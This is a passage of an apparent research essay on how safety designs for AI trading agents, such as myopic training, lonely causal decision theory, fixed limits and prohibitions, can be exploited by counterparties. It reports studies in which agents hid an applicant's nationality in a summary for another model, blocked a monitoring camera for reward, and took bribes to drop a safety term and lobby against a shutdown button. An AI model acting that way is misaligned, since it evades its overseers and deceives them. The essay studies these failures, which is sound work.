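*Contract Design and Self-Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) works out the most profitable contracts for present-biased customers, including those who misjudge their own future impatience. When the effort comes first and the benefit later, as with exercise, the firm charges less per visit than the visit costs it and makes its money from a flat fee, which customers accept because they expect to go often. When the pleasure comes first, as with credit-card spending, the firm charges more than cost for use, because customers expect to use the card less than they will. In both cases the firm delays fees and makes leaving expensive. Present bias harms customers in this model only if they fail to foresee it.

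In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the same two economists examined the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit, and lost an average of $600 over their membership. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled. These members paid extra for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had committed to a full year. On average, monthly members cancelled 2.3 full months after their last visit and paid $187 for those months.

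Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïveté about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, found a similar pattern in loans with cheap basic terms and large penalties for deferring repayment. Suppose a borrower counts any later payment at half the weight of an immediate one, and owes $100 at date 1, or $180 at date 2 if they defer. At signing, these count as $50 and $90, so the borrower plans to repay on time. At date 1, the $100 is immediate and counts in full, while the $180 still counts as $90, so the borrower defers. In their model, competition removes the lenders' profits but not the penalties, and even borrowers who only slightly underestimate their impatience can suffer large losses.

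This evidence only partly applies to AI agents. Software can cancel a subscription on schedule, so it need not procrastinate as gym members do. But if an agent gives weight only to what happens in its current step, and cancelling takes any effort or money now while the saving comes next month, it will never cancel. Accurate self-knowledge protects customers in the 2004 model, but not this agent, which may predict exactly what the subscription will cost and still give that cost no weight.

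### LCDT and the assumption of having no influence

Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) makes an agent ignore its influence on other agents' decisions. The 2021 post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposed it as a way to rule out deception. An ordinary causal decision theorist traces the effects of each option through a causal diagram and picks the option with the best effects. An LCDT agent first cuts the last link in every path from its own decision to another agent's decision or to its own later decisions, and replaces those links with a fixed estimate of how it usually behaves. It therefore expects other agents to respond to its typical behaviour, whatever it does this time.

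Deceiving someone looks pointless to an agent that ignores its influence on others, but so does asking a person to open a door, as the post concedes. The agent can still learn how people really respond to it, because it ignores its influence only when making a decision.

The post doesn't discuss markets, but its definition also applies to a trading agent. Suppose the agent wants to sell the 1,000 shares from the earlier example of a forced sale. If the bids are already waiting in an order book that matches trades mechanically, other traders made their decisions before the agent acted, so it has no influence on those decisions to ignore. It correctly expects the price to fall from $100 to $90. However, it ignores its influence on what traders do next. If it sells in ten batches, it expects the usual new bids to arrive between them, although real traders may notice the pattern and sell ahead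 of it.

The LCDT agent cannot hold out for a better price in repeated bargaining. Suppose a part costs a supplier $50 to make and is worth $100 to the agent, and the supplier offers it for $99 every year. An ordinary buyer might refuse this year to get a lower price next year. The LCDT agent expects the same offer next year whether it refuses or not, so it accepts. If an ordinary buyer would have bargained the price down to $75, the principal loses $24 a year.

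The agent does even worse when it makes the offers. It assumes that the price it names can't affect the other side's decision to accept or refuse. As a seller, it would ask for the largest sum it could name and would probably never sell anything.

The agent also sees no reason to protect its reputation by keeping promises. Counterparties who learn this will ask for payment in advance, but the agent will refuse because it assumes that paying can't affect whether they deliver. The principal therefore loses useful trades, and no one else gets richer. On the other hand, the agent would never pay a blackmailer, because it assumes that the payment can't change what the blackmailer does.

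In the comments on the post, Holtman described a footballer who is stronger at shooting to the left. If the goalkeeper learns from earlier shots, the player should vary the side, because the goalkeeper will exploit any fixed habit. An agent that follows LCDT plans as if the goalkeeper won't learn from its shots, so it has no reason to vary them. A market maker that followed LCDT would have the same weakness against customers who study its quotes.

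Joe Collman, another participant, objected that the agent's picture of the world becomes inconsistent. If it burns someone's kite, it must still expect that person to fly the kite, because it assumes it can't affect the person's decision. An LCDT trader could buy a supplier's entire stock and still count on the supplier to fill another order tomorrow. Almost every action changes somebody's options slightly, so Collman argued that a consistent LCDT agent would have to believe that it influences nothing. He added that the agent would accept terrible effects on other people, or through them, for a tiny gain elsewhere.

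Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the post, accepted the inconsistency but replied that it appears only when the agent makes decisions and doesn't damage what it learns. He also argued that an LCDT agent has no reason to hide bad behaviour during training, so developers can see and correct it. That is a reasonable defence against deception, but it protects less against exploiters, who may first appear after training.

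Hubinger prefers using LCDT agents to simulate careful human reasoning rather than to deal with people directly. An LCDT agent that accurately simulated a careful human trader would bargain as that trader does, so an exploiter could take only what the trader would have lost.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Like an agent that follows ordinary causal decision theory, an LCDT agent can lose money to a predictor because it treats the contents of two boxes as already settled. The predictor in the game that Casper described is infallible, but Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) showed in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that a predictor can be wrong fairly often and still profit.

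In their version, a buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. The box the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents. As in Casper's game, a causal decision theorist buys a box anyway, because at least one box seems to have a 50% or higher chance of containing $3, which would make it worth at least $1.50.

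The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can offer a prize of $2.10. The buyer then values the better box at $1.05 or more, but the seller expects to pay out only 94.5 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, so even people are predictable enough. Software is easier to exploit, because a seller who has the code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

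They also turned the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The causal decision theorist predicts that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An LCDT agent would refuse to pay, because it assumes that the payment can't affect whether the seller makes the offer on Tuesday. It would then buy a box anyway and lose 25 cents on average, instead of a certain 20.

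The buyer can defend itself by tossing a coin to choose a box. This works if the seller can neither predict the result nor punish the buyer for tossing, but a seller who sees the toss could empty both boxes. The buyer could also follow the plan it would have committed to on Monday, which avoids the 20-cent fee but not the loss on the boxes. A buyer that considers several probability estimates, and judges each option by the estimate least favourable to it, declines both boxes.

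A safety modification causes this loss only if the unmodified agent would have avoided it, so it adds nothing to the loss of an agent that already follows causal decision theory. But *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests giving agents a "dumb" decision theory that makes no deals with copies or other versions of themselves, and causal decision theory meets most of the requirements for such a theory. A designer who chose causal decision theory for that reason would be introducing the weakness.

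### Free samples for a learning buyer

Many bidding programs learn from past results. They keep a running total of what each possible bid would have earned, and usually choose the bid with the highest total. Researchers judge these programs by their regret, which is the difference between what the program earned and what the best single action would have earned if repeated in every round. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. These algorithms weren't designed for safety, but they are myopic like LCDT, because they ignore how today's bid will affect tomorrow's price.

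*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can take advantage of such a buyer. In its example, scaled up to dollars, the buyer values the item each round at $25 half of the time, $50 a quarter of the time and $100 a quarter of the time. The best fixed price earns the seller $25 a round, or $30,000 over 1,200 rounds.

Instead, the seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and then charges $100. The buyer keeps a separate total for each value:

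- When the item is worth $100, the buyer never loses by buying and continues to the end.
- When it is worth $50, the buyer gains $50 on each free item and loses $50 on each later one. The total stays above zero until the last round, so the buyer keeps overpaying.
- When it is worth $25, the buyer gains $25 and then loses $75. The total reaches zero around round 800, and the buyer stops.

The seller earns $20,000 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and another $20,000 in the last 400 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time, for a total of $40,000. With more elaborate prices, the seller can take nearly all of the $60,000 that the items are worth to the buyer. Braverman and colleagues proved that this works against any "mean-based" learner, one that rarely picks an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action. Several standard algorithms are mean-based.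 *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several such buyers.

The seller can extract the full amount only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth. A rule against overbidding reduces the loss but does not remove it, because the seller in the example can still earn $35,000 by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it later.

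Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, found the same weakness outside auctions. In their example the exploiter chooses Top or Bottom, and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell gives the exploiter's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

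If the exploiter announced a strategy in advance and kept to it, and the learner made its best reply, the exploiter could get at most 0 a round, a benchmark called the Stackelberg value. But the exploiter can do better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The learner starts with Left, but after the switch Left's total soon drops below zero. Middle now gives the learner 1 a round, but its earlier losses keep its total negative almost to the end. Right then has the highest total, at zero, so the learner plays it for nearly all of the second half, and the exploiter gets 2 a round.

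The learner has almost no ordinary regret, because Middle would have earned nothing over the whole game. But in the rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it 1 per round. Swap regret captures this by measuring, for each action, how much better the learner would have done by replacing that action with another one wherever it appeared. Deng and colleagues proved that if swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the exploiter's average gain can't stay above the Stackelberg value. The same limit holds for any no-regret learner with only two actions, or in a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

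The auction buyer in the $100 example had only two bids and still lost, because its value changed from round to round. Braverman and colleagues therefore adapted the remedy to changing values. Their improved buyer also checks whether it would have done better by acting as it does when the item is worth less. When the item is worth $50, this buyer would notice that the policy it uses when the item is worth $25 stopped buying at round 800, and would stop then too. The seller can then earn essentially no more than by charging the best fixed price.

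Full protection also requires low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without it, an exploiter can gain far more than the Stackelberg value in some game. Known methods can convert any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. However, Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that learning can then be very slow, and that games with private information or several stages need stronger conditions.

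The remedy can make a myopic agent harder to exploit while preserving one part of its myopia. The agent calculates swap regret entirely from past rounds, so it doesn't need to plan how to influence the seller. The remedy still leaves the seller with the Stackelberg value, so a monopolist can go on charging a monopoly price.

### How developers train myopic agents

The most developed current method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *MONA* (2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what happens many steps later. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The agent can therefore learn actions with distant benefits, but only if the overseer can foresee those benefits.

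A trading agent trained this way would not necessarily sell the $200 bond for $28. If the overseer knew what the bond was worth, the agent would learn to ask for about $200. It would also learn to refuse to take on a $1,000 debt in exchange for $1, if the overseer noticed the debt. An exploiter would therefore look for contracts that the overseer misjudges, such as one with a costly renewal clause deep in the terms.

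MONA could also make such a mistake last longer. Farquhar and colleagues advise against basing approval on how the agent's actions turn out. When they based it on simulated outcomes in a loan-review task, the agent learned to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, and a second model used the hidden information. But while an ordinary agent that lost money on renewal clauses would learn from the losses, a MONA agent would learn only from losses that arrived within the same step. Otherwise, it would keep signing contracts with those clauses until the overseer changed its estimate.

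MONA prevented multi-step cheating in all three environments where Farquhar and colleagues tested it. In one, a language model wrote tests for its own code, and in another it reviewed loan applications. In the third, a simulated agent monitored by a camera pushed boxes into a hole and could earn extra reward by blocking the camera. None of the environments contained a counterparty who could profit from the agent's short horizon. The loan applications were synthetic texts that didn't adapt to the agent's decisions. The researchers expected some loss of performance and judged MONA "probably unnecessary" for the systems of early 2025.

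Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the camera task. In the original results, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. After MONA training with a perfect overseer, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In his best run, the agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the poor performance to too little training. His experiments tested whether an imperfect overseer would let cheating return, again without an opponent trying to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

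## Agents bound by fixed limits and prohibitions

An agent bound by a fixed limit can lose money even when it understands a trade perfectly, because the limit can force it to sell at a bad time that others can predict. A myopic agent, by contrast, loses money because it ignores part of what it agrees to. A prohibition can also make an agent pay too much to avoid breaking it, which lets an exploiter demand money by threatening to cause a violation.

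### Selling to stay above a floor

Suppose a designer wants an agent never to lose more than a fifth of its principal's money. One common method is constant-proportion portfolio insurance. The agent works out how far its wealth exceeds a floor and holds a fixed multiple of that cushion in shares:

shares held = multiplier × (wealth − floor)

If the agent has wealth of $100 million and a floor of $80 million, its cushion is $20 million. With a multiplier of 4, it holds $80 million in shares and the other $20 million in cash. If share prices fall by 5%, its shares are worth $76 million and its wealth is $96 million. The cushion has shrunk to $16 million, so the rule allows only $64 million in shares, and the agent must sell $12 million.

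The same rule makes the agent buy when prices rise, so it sells low and buys high. If the price drops from $100 to $95 and then recovers, this costs the agent about $630,000, because the $12 million of shares it sold at $95 would be worth $12.63 million at $100. In return, the agent stays above its floor unless prices fall by more than 25% before it can trade. A principal may consider this a fair exchange, but someone who knows the rule can deliberately cause the price fall.

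Suppose the share price falls by $1 for every 50,000 shares that anyone sells, and rises by $1 for every 50,000 that anyone buys. An exploiter borrows 250,000 shares and sells them, which moves the price from $100 to $95 and brings in $24.375 million. The agent must then sell $12 million of shares, or about 126,000, which pushes the price to about $92.48. The exploiter buys back its 250,000 shares for about $23.745 million, making a profit of $630,000. If the agent had not sold, the exploiter would have broken even.

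The agent received about $11.8 million for shares that were worth $12.6 million before the attack. If the price later returns to $100, the agent has lost about $790,000, which goes partly to the exploiter and partly to ordinary buyers. The damage is greater if the agent recalculates before the exploiter buys back. At $92.48 its wealth is only about $94.1 million, so the rule makes it sell another $5.8 million of shares, which lowers the price again.

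### October 1987

Portfolio insurance had its largest test in the American stock market crash of October 1987. Insurance firms were then using computer models to manage $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, according to the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). A typical model required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. (The rule above would require 24%.) Many pension funds had bought more shares than usual because they expected the insurance to get them out of the market in time.

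Between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October, share prices fell by about 10%, after poor trade figures and a tax bill that would have discouraged takeovers. Under their models, the insurers then had to sell at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders understood the models and could see that the insurers were behind. The Task Force concluded that some of these traders sold ahead of the insurers, hoping to buy back at lower prices. On the Friday, seven such institutions each sold more than $100 million of shares, and four of them also bought more than $100 million.

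On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares and about $4 billion of stock-index futures. Their futures sales made up over 40% of the day's futures volume, excluding market makers' own trades. The main futures contract fell by 29%, so insurers that relied on futures got worse prices than the fall in the share index suggests. These sales were only a small fraction of what the insurers' models required.

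The limit also failed to guarantee the floor. When the Dow fell 31% in four trading days, an agent that started with $80 million in shares and $20 million in cash, and could not sell, would have finished with $75.2 million, below its $80 million floor.

It is less clear how much money the other traders took from the insurers. In the Task Force's sample of large investors on the New York Stock Exchange, the trading-oriented institutions sold $6.1 billion of shares from 15 to 20 October and bought $4.9 billion. As a group, they had not bought back everything they sold, whereas a successful predator would have. However, these totals leave out futures, which they might have bought at lower prices.

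The American futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), also doubted that insurance and futures trading had driven prices down in a spiral. It argued that such a spiral explains at most a brief and limited adjustment between futures and share prices, which resulted from a general fall in share values rather than causing it. Even if the regulator was right, the insurers' rules still made them sell at some of the worst prices in the market's history, and other traders knew the insurers would have to sell.

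### Stop-loss orders near round numbers

A stop-loss order is a simpler limit. It instructs a dealer to sell once a price falls to a set level, or to buy once it rises to one. In *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets*, Osler (2002) looked for the effect of these orders on exchange rates. Only the customer and the bank know about an individual order, but customers choose predictable levels. Among 9,655 orders at the Royal Bank of Scotland, the executed stop-loss orders tended to lie just beyond round numbers. Of the buy orders, 14.3% had trigger rates ending in 01 to 10, and only 6.9% in 90 to 99.

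If these orders push prices further in the same direction, exchange rates should move faster after crossing a round number. Osler tested this with minute-by-minute quotes from January 1996 to April 1998. In the 15 minutes after crossing a round number, the dollar-mark rate moved by an average of 0.061%, compared with 0.054% after crossing an arbitrary number. The average move was larger at round numbers in 51 of 58 ten-day periods.

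She also compared stop-loss orders with take-profit orders, which sell after a rise or buy after a fall and so push against the trend. Take-profit orders cluster at the round numbers themselves, and the dollar-mark rate turned back from round numbers 59.3% of the time, compared with 54.8% for arbitrary numbers. The rate moved further, and for longer, after crossing a round number than after turning back from one. Osler took this as evidence that one group of stop-loss orders sometimes triggers the next.

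Currency traders call setting off such orders on purpose "running the stops". Osler's tests can't distinguish deliberate attacks from ordinary price movements. The average difference of 0.007 percentage points is small, worth $70 on a $1 million position before trading costs, but the effect in single episodes can be much larger. On 7 March 2002 the dollar fell by over 3% against the yen, and Deutsche Bank described waves of stop-loss selling as it dropped below ¥130.50 and then ¥130. An agent's limit is easier for an exploiter to guess if it is a round number.

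### Why other traders sell first

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model of predatory trading shows when a forced sale attracts other sellers. Ordinary investors will hold more of an asset only if its price falls, so the price depends on how many shares the large traders hold:

price = long-run value − λ × (total shares − shares held by large traders)

Here λ is the change in price for each share that large traders buy or sell. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's main example, the long-run value is $140, there are 40 shares and λ is $1. Two large traders hold 8 shares each, which makes the price $116. One must sell everything. The other knows about the sale and has enough capital to hold up to 10 shares.

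If the second trader did nothing, the forced seller would push the price from $116 to $108 and receive $896. Instead, each trader sells 8 shares at the same speed. The price falls to $100, and each receives $864. The second trader then buys back 8 shares for $832, and two more to reach its limit, and the price settles at $110. It has made $32 from selling and buying back the 8 shares, the same amount that the forced seller lost.

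The predator keeps selling even below $110, the price at which it knows the market will settle. It sells its last share for an average of $101 and can buy it back for $100.50, because the forced seller is still pushing the price down.

When several predators compete, each wants to buy back before the others, so they stop selling sooner and the price falls less. Their spare capital determines whether they sell at all. Suppose three large traders can each hold 10 shares, and one must sell. If each starts with more than 5 shares, the other two sell first and buy back later. If each starts with fewer than 5, the other two have so much room for cheap shares that they compete to buy immediately, and the price rises.

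An agent can't count on other traders to keep that much capital in reserve. Idle capital earns nothing in normal times, so traders hold it only if they expect a crisis to make it profitable. In the model's equilibrium, they always hold too little to prevent predation when somebody has to sell.

Forced sales can also spread. If the falling price pushes another trader below its own wealth limit, that trader has to sell too. The more forced sellers traders expect, the more wealth each trader needs to survive. This matters for AI agents because many principals may use the same model with the same limits. A thousand small agents that all sell after a 5% fall affect the market much as one very large agent would.

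Legal and contractual prohibitions have the same effect as a floor on wealth. Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that many institutions must sell the bonds of a company that restructures its debts. They cite work by Hradsky and Long, who found that bond prices fall too far after default announcements. Brunnermeier and Pedersen advise keeping risk rules flexible and confidential. This advice is hard to follow with a safety limit, because regulators and customers may want to know exactly what the agent will do.

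### When it helps to announce a sale

In *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, Admati and Pfleiderer (1991) found that traders typically reduce their trading costs by announcing the size of their orders in advance rather than keeping it secret. An announcement can show that the seller has no bad news about the asset, and it gives buyers time to prepare. Brunnermeier and Pedersen suggest that in 1987, by contrast, long-term investors failed to buy partly because they mistook the insurers' forced sales for sales by people with bad news.

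Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2015), in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, developed a model that connects predatory and sunshine trading. Its main variable is how quickly the price recovers after a sale. Suppose an agent must sell 20 units, the starting price is $100, and each unit sold lowers the price by 5 cents. Other traders can trade before, during and after the sale. Their formulas give these prices for the agent:

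| How long the fall in price lasts | Nobody else knows | One trader knows | Many competing traders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| It disappears before the next period | $99.00 | $99.33 | $99.67 |
| It never disappears | $99.00 | $98.67 | $99.00 |

In the first row, a single informed trader sells 3⅓ units beforehand, buys 6⅔ from the agent and sells the remaining 3⅓ afterwards. The price has recovered from the early sale by the time the agent trades, so the informed trader has only spread the sale over a longer period. The agent gets a better price even though somebody traded ahead of it. In the second row, the informed trader sells 13⅓ units beforehand, and the agent has to sell at the resulting lower price. The agent breaks even when about 76% of the fall lasts into the next period. Competition among informed traders helps the agent unless the fall is permanent.

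Bessembinder and colleagues tested these ideas on the United States Oil Fund, which tracks the oil price by holding futures. Every month the fund must sell its expiring contracts and buy later ones, on dates it publishes. A trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that profiting from the fund was "like taking candy from a baby". By February 2009 the fund was selling 85,055 contracts in one day, 16% of that day's trading in the expiring contract.

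The trading records of individual accounts showed little or no predation. On the announced days, more accounts offered to trade with the fund, the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower, and prices recovered from a sale of the expiring contract within about a minute. The fund performed poorly relative to the oil price mainly because futures prices include the cost of storing oil. But prices also moved against the fund before each switch by an average of 0.25%, or about 3% a year. Open announcements may have deterred predatory traders, but trading so much on a fixed schedule was still expensive for the fund.

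Evidence from other funds is mixed. Bessembinder and colleagues cite a study by Mou, who found that investors could earn significant profits by trading before commodity-index funds moved to new contracts, and one by Stoll and Whaley, who found little or no effect on prices. Vanguard, a large index-fund manager, kept the exact timing secret when one of its funds switched indexes.

An agent with a safety limit is often in a worse position than the oil fund. The fund sells on a fixed date, usually in a calm market, and buys a similar contract at the same time. An agent with a floor sells after prices have fallen, when other agents may have to sell too and buyers have less spare capital. The Bessembinder model also assumes a fixed sale size. But if the agent sells only when the price reaches a trigger, early sales by others can cause a sale that would not otherwise have happened. A quick price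 recovery then protects the agent less, because it may already have sold at the bottom.

A long record of good prices doesn't rule out predation. Bessembinder and colleagues cite a model by Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan in which traders normally help one another but prey on a forced seller when the profit is large enough.

### The price of a safety term

Prohibitions create a different weakness when an agent weights them very heavily. Holtman examined this in the simulated car factory, where a correcting term stops the agent from lobbying against the button that ends petrol car production. Just before step three, a character he calls the Bribal Cat offers the agent some free petrol cars if it removes the correcting term from its own reward function.

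The agent refused a bribe of four petrol cars but accepted six. Each car is worth 2 units before the button press, so the agent gave up its safety term for at most 12 units. It then lobbied to delay the press. In some simulations it started lobbying before it took the bribe, because it could foresee that it would accept.

Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 units for any change to the reward function. The agent now refused a bribe of 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006. The penalty increased the required bribe only by its own value, since 5,000 cars are worth 10,000 units, so a briber with enough cars could still get the agent to give up the safety term.

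The same penalty makes the agent easy to threaten. Holtman did not simulate this, but he noted that an attacker could demand two cars and threaten to alter the reward function if the agent refused. Two cars are worth 4 units. If the attacker would carry out the threat with probability p, refusing costs the agent about 10,000 × p units, so it pays when

10,000 × p > 4, or p > 0.04%

The agent will therefore pay if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 2,500 chance that the attacker is serious. Without the penalty, losing the correcting term would cost it between 8 and 12 units, as its response to the bribes shows, and it would pay two cars only if the probability were at least a third. With a threshold of 1 in 2,500, an attacker hardly needs to be able to carry out its threat. The factory earns 20 units per step, so five such threats per step would take all its income. A threat that the agent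 thought had a 1% chance of being real could extract up to 100 units, or 50 cars, at once.

An exploiter doesn't need to threaten the agent. Holtman warned that an agent with too large a penalty would spend heavily on protecting its reward function from unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites. A seller of protective equipment could charge the agent up to 100 units for removing a 1% risk.

Raising the penalty makes the agent harder to bribe and easier to threaten by the same factor. At 1 million units, the Cat would need about 500,000 cars, but a demand for two cars would succeed if the threatened outcome had a probability of 0.0004%. An absolute prohibition is the limiting case, because an agent that treats a forbidden outcome as worse than any loss of money will pay everything it has to make that outcome even slightly less likely.

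This leverage depends on how the designer words the prohibition. Holtman's penalty applies to every change in the reward function, whoever makes it. A rule that prohibited only the agent's own changes would not give outsiders the same leverage, because an attacker's change would not break the rule. But the agent would then have no extra reason to defend its safety term against attackers.

An exploiter can also take advantage of rules about the agent's own actions by arranging a situation in which every permitted action is expensive. Suppose a principal forbids an agent to borrow. The agent has $50,000 in cash and a machine worth $200,000, and a creditor can demand $60,000 at any time. If the creditor demands payment, an ordinary business would borrow $10,000 for a week and pay perhaps $20 in interest. The agent has to sell the machine that day, and the creditor may be the only buyer available.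 If the creditor offers $150,000, the prohibition costs the principal $50,000.

### Refusing every threat

One defence is never to give in to threats. An attacker who knows that the agent won't give in has no reason to threaten it, unless the attacker would gain from carrying out the threat anyway. We can therefore sort threats by whether the attacker would still cause the harm if it were certain that the agent would never give in.

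If the agent refused to pay, Holtman's attacker probably wouldn't corrupt the factory, because doing so earns it nothing. The exploiter who can push a share price down to $95 would still attack, because it makes $630,000 by doing so. The attack costs the agent $790,000, so the exploiter might offer to leave the price alone for $700,000. Paying would save the agent $90,000 this time, but another exploiter could make the same demand tomorrow. The agent would do better to change the rule that makes the attack profitable.

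A policy of refusal works only if the agent keeps to it when a threat arrives. If the agent recalculates at that moment, it again compares 4 units with 10,000 × p and pays, whatever it said beforehand. Keeping to the policy sometimes means accepting a small chance of the outcome that its designers wanted to prevent, which an agent that puts the prohibition above everything else can't do. An agent that follows lonely causal decision theory doesn't need the policy, because it never pays blackmailers.

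Refusal also has a cost when attackers don't know about the policy, or carry out their threats anyway to frighten others. Suppose each attacker has a 0.1% chance of carrying out a threat that costs 10,000 units. Refusing then costs an average of 10 units per threat, while paying costs 4. The policy saves money only if it prevents more than 60% of the threats that a paying agent would have received. It is more likely to do so if many attackers learn about it, and if copies of the agent all behave the same way.

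The agent must also distinguish threats from hard bargaining. A supplier that won't deliver for less than $90 is bargaining, and an agent that treats every hard bargain as blackmail will lose useful trades. An attacker can exploit this distinction by disguising a threat as a security service. The attacker could also bet on the agent's failure, so that carrying out the threat becomes profitable.

### Bargaining without lying

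Designers may also forbid an agent from lying, or require it to disclose what it knows. These rules disadvantage the agent in bargaining to different degrees. In the earlier example, a part costs a supplier $50 to make and is worth $100 to the agent. If the agent must reveal its reservation price when asked, the supplier can charge $99 instead of perhaps $75.

An agent that may not lie can decline to answer a question, but it reveals nothing only if it declines whatever the true answer is. Suppose a supplier knows that a part is worth $60, $80 or $100 to the agent, and asks which. If the agent answers whenever the value is $60 or $80, because a low figure helps it bargain, the supplier can infer from its silence that the value is $100.

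The principal can also give the agent a real spending limit. An agent authorized to pay at most $80 can truthfully say so, and a supplier with costs of $50 will probably accept. But the agent loses every deal with a supplier whose costs are between $80 and $100, even though the part would have been worth buying.

Honesty has some commercial value. If suppliers know that an agent can't lie, they will believe it when it says that a competitor has offered the part for $70. Attackers will also believe it when it says that it never pays, and a policy of refusal works only if attackers believe it.

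A duty to disclose planned trades can help or hurt the agent for the same reasons as sunshine trading. If the agent answers questions privately, the first person to ask whether it is about to sell becomes the single informed trader in the Bessembinder model, who can lower the price the agent gets when the market recovers slowly. If the agent announces the sale to everyone at once, informed traders have to compete, and in that model the agent does at least as well as if it had kept the sale secret.

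## Agents that assume the worst or avoid risk

A fixed limit protects only against dangers that designers can describe in advance. Caution is more general because it affects how the agent values every option. A cautious agent may distrust its own probabilities and judge each option by the least favourable estimate, or it may trust its probabilities but dislike uncertain payoffs. In both cases, it will sell an uncertain asset for too little, which an exploiter can take advantage of.

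### Worst-case choice and the no-trade range

Suppose an agent believes only that the probability of an event lies between 30% and 60%. In the standard model, from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), the agent calculates each option's average payoff under every probability in that range. It then picks the option whose lowest average is highest.

Suppose a claim pays $1 if the event happens. The worst case for a buyer is a 30% probability, so the agent buys only below $0.30. If the agent sells a claim it doesn't own, it will owe $1 if the event happens, so its worst case is 60% and it sells only above $0.60. *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio* (Dow and Werlang, 1992) shows that any investor who starts with safe wealth and distrusts its probabilities has a similar range of prices at which it won't trade. *Statistical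 Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (Walley, 1991) builds a theory of probability on the highest buying price and the lowest selling price.

The gap between the agent's buying and selling prices prevents a Dutch book. The chance that the event doesn't happen is between 40% and 70%, so the agent pays less than $0.40 for a claim that pays $1 in that case. An exploiter who sells it both claims receives less than $0.70 and must pay out $1. Buying both from the agent costs more than $1.30 and returns $1. More generally, the agent accepts a trade only if it raises the worst-case average of its wealth. A series of trades that lost money in every outcome would lower that average, so the agent can't accept such a series while its range of probabilities stays the same.

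The caution that protects the agent also makes it refuse some good trades. If the unmodified benchmark gives the event a 45% probability, it will buy claims at $0.35 and expect to make 10 cents on each. The cautious agent refuses, which costs its principal an average of $1,000 on 10,000 claims if the benchmark's estimate is right. Refusing is sometimes wise, because a seller at $0.35 may know that the event is unlikely.

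The no-trade range also depends on the agent starting with nothing at stake. Suppose the principal already owns 1,000 of these claims, and they trade at $0.45. The agent values them at their worst case of $0.30, so it will sell them privately for $0.31, and an exploiter can resell them for a profit of $140. Insurers can also overcharge the agent. If it thinks the chance of a fire is between 1% and 4%, it will pay up to $4 for $100 of cover, even if insurers know the chance is 2%. Competing buyers and insurers would move both prices towards the fair ones.

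### When news widens the range

The protection against Dutch books can fail once the agent learns something. In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) studied cases in which the agent's range of probabilities widens whatever it learns.

Suppose a claim pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The agent values it at $50 and buys it from an exploiter for $49. The agent also puts the chance of an unrelated takeover at anywhere from 10% to 90%. Someone who knows both results then reveals only whether they match (heads with a takeover, or tails without one). If they match, the coin landed heads exactly if the takeover happened, and if they don't, it landed heads exactly if the takeover didn't happen. In both cases, the agent's range for heads becomes 10% to 90%, so the claim's worst-case value falls to $10. The exploiter buys it back for $11, making $38 without needing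 any opinion about the takeover.

Hellman and Pintér (2024) proved in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* that if an agent has a single probability for each event, its initial belief is safe from such pumps exactly when that belief is a weighted average of the beliefs the agent might hold after the news. The worst-case agent's valuations break a similar rule, because $50 can't be an average of $10 and $10.

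The agent could instead refuse to sell unless every probability in its range favoured the sale. It would then refuse any price below $90 and keep the claim. But it would no longer rank all its options by their worst case, since it would have no preference between keeping the claim and selling it for $50.

### When news reverses a plan

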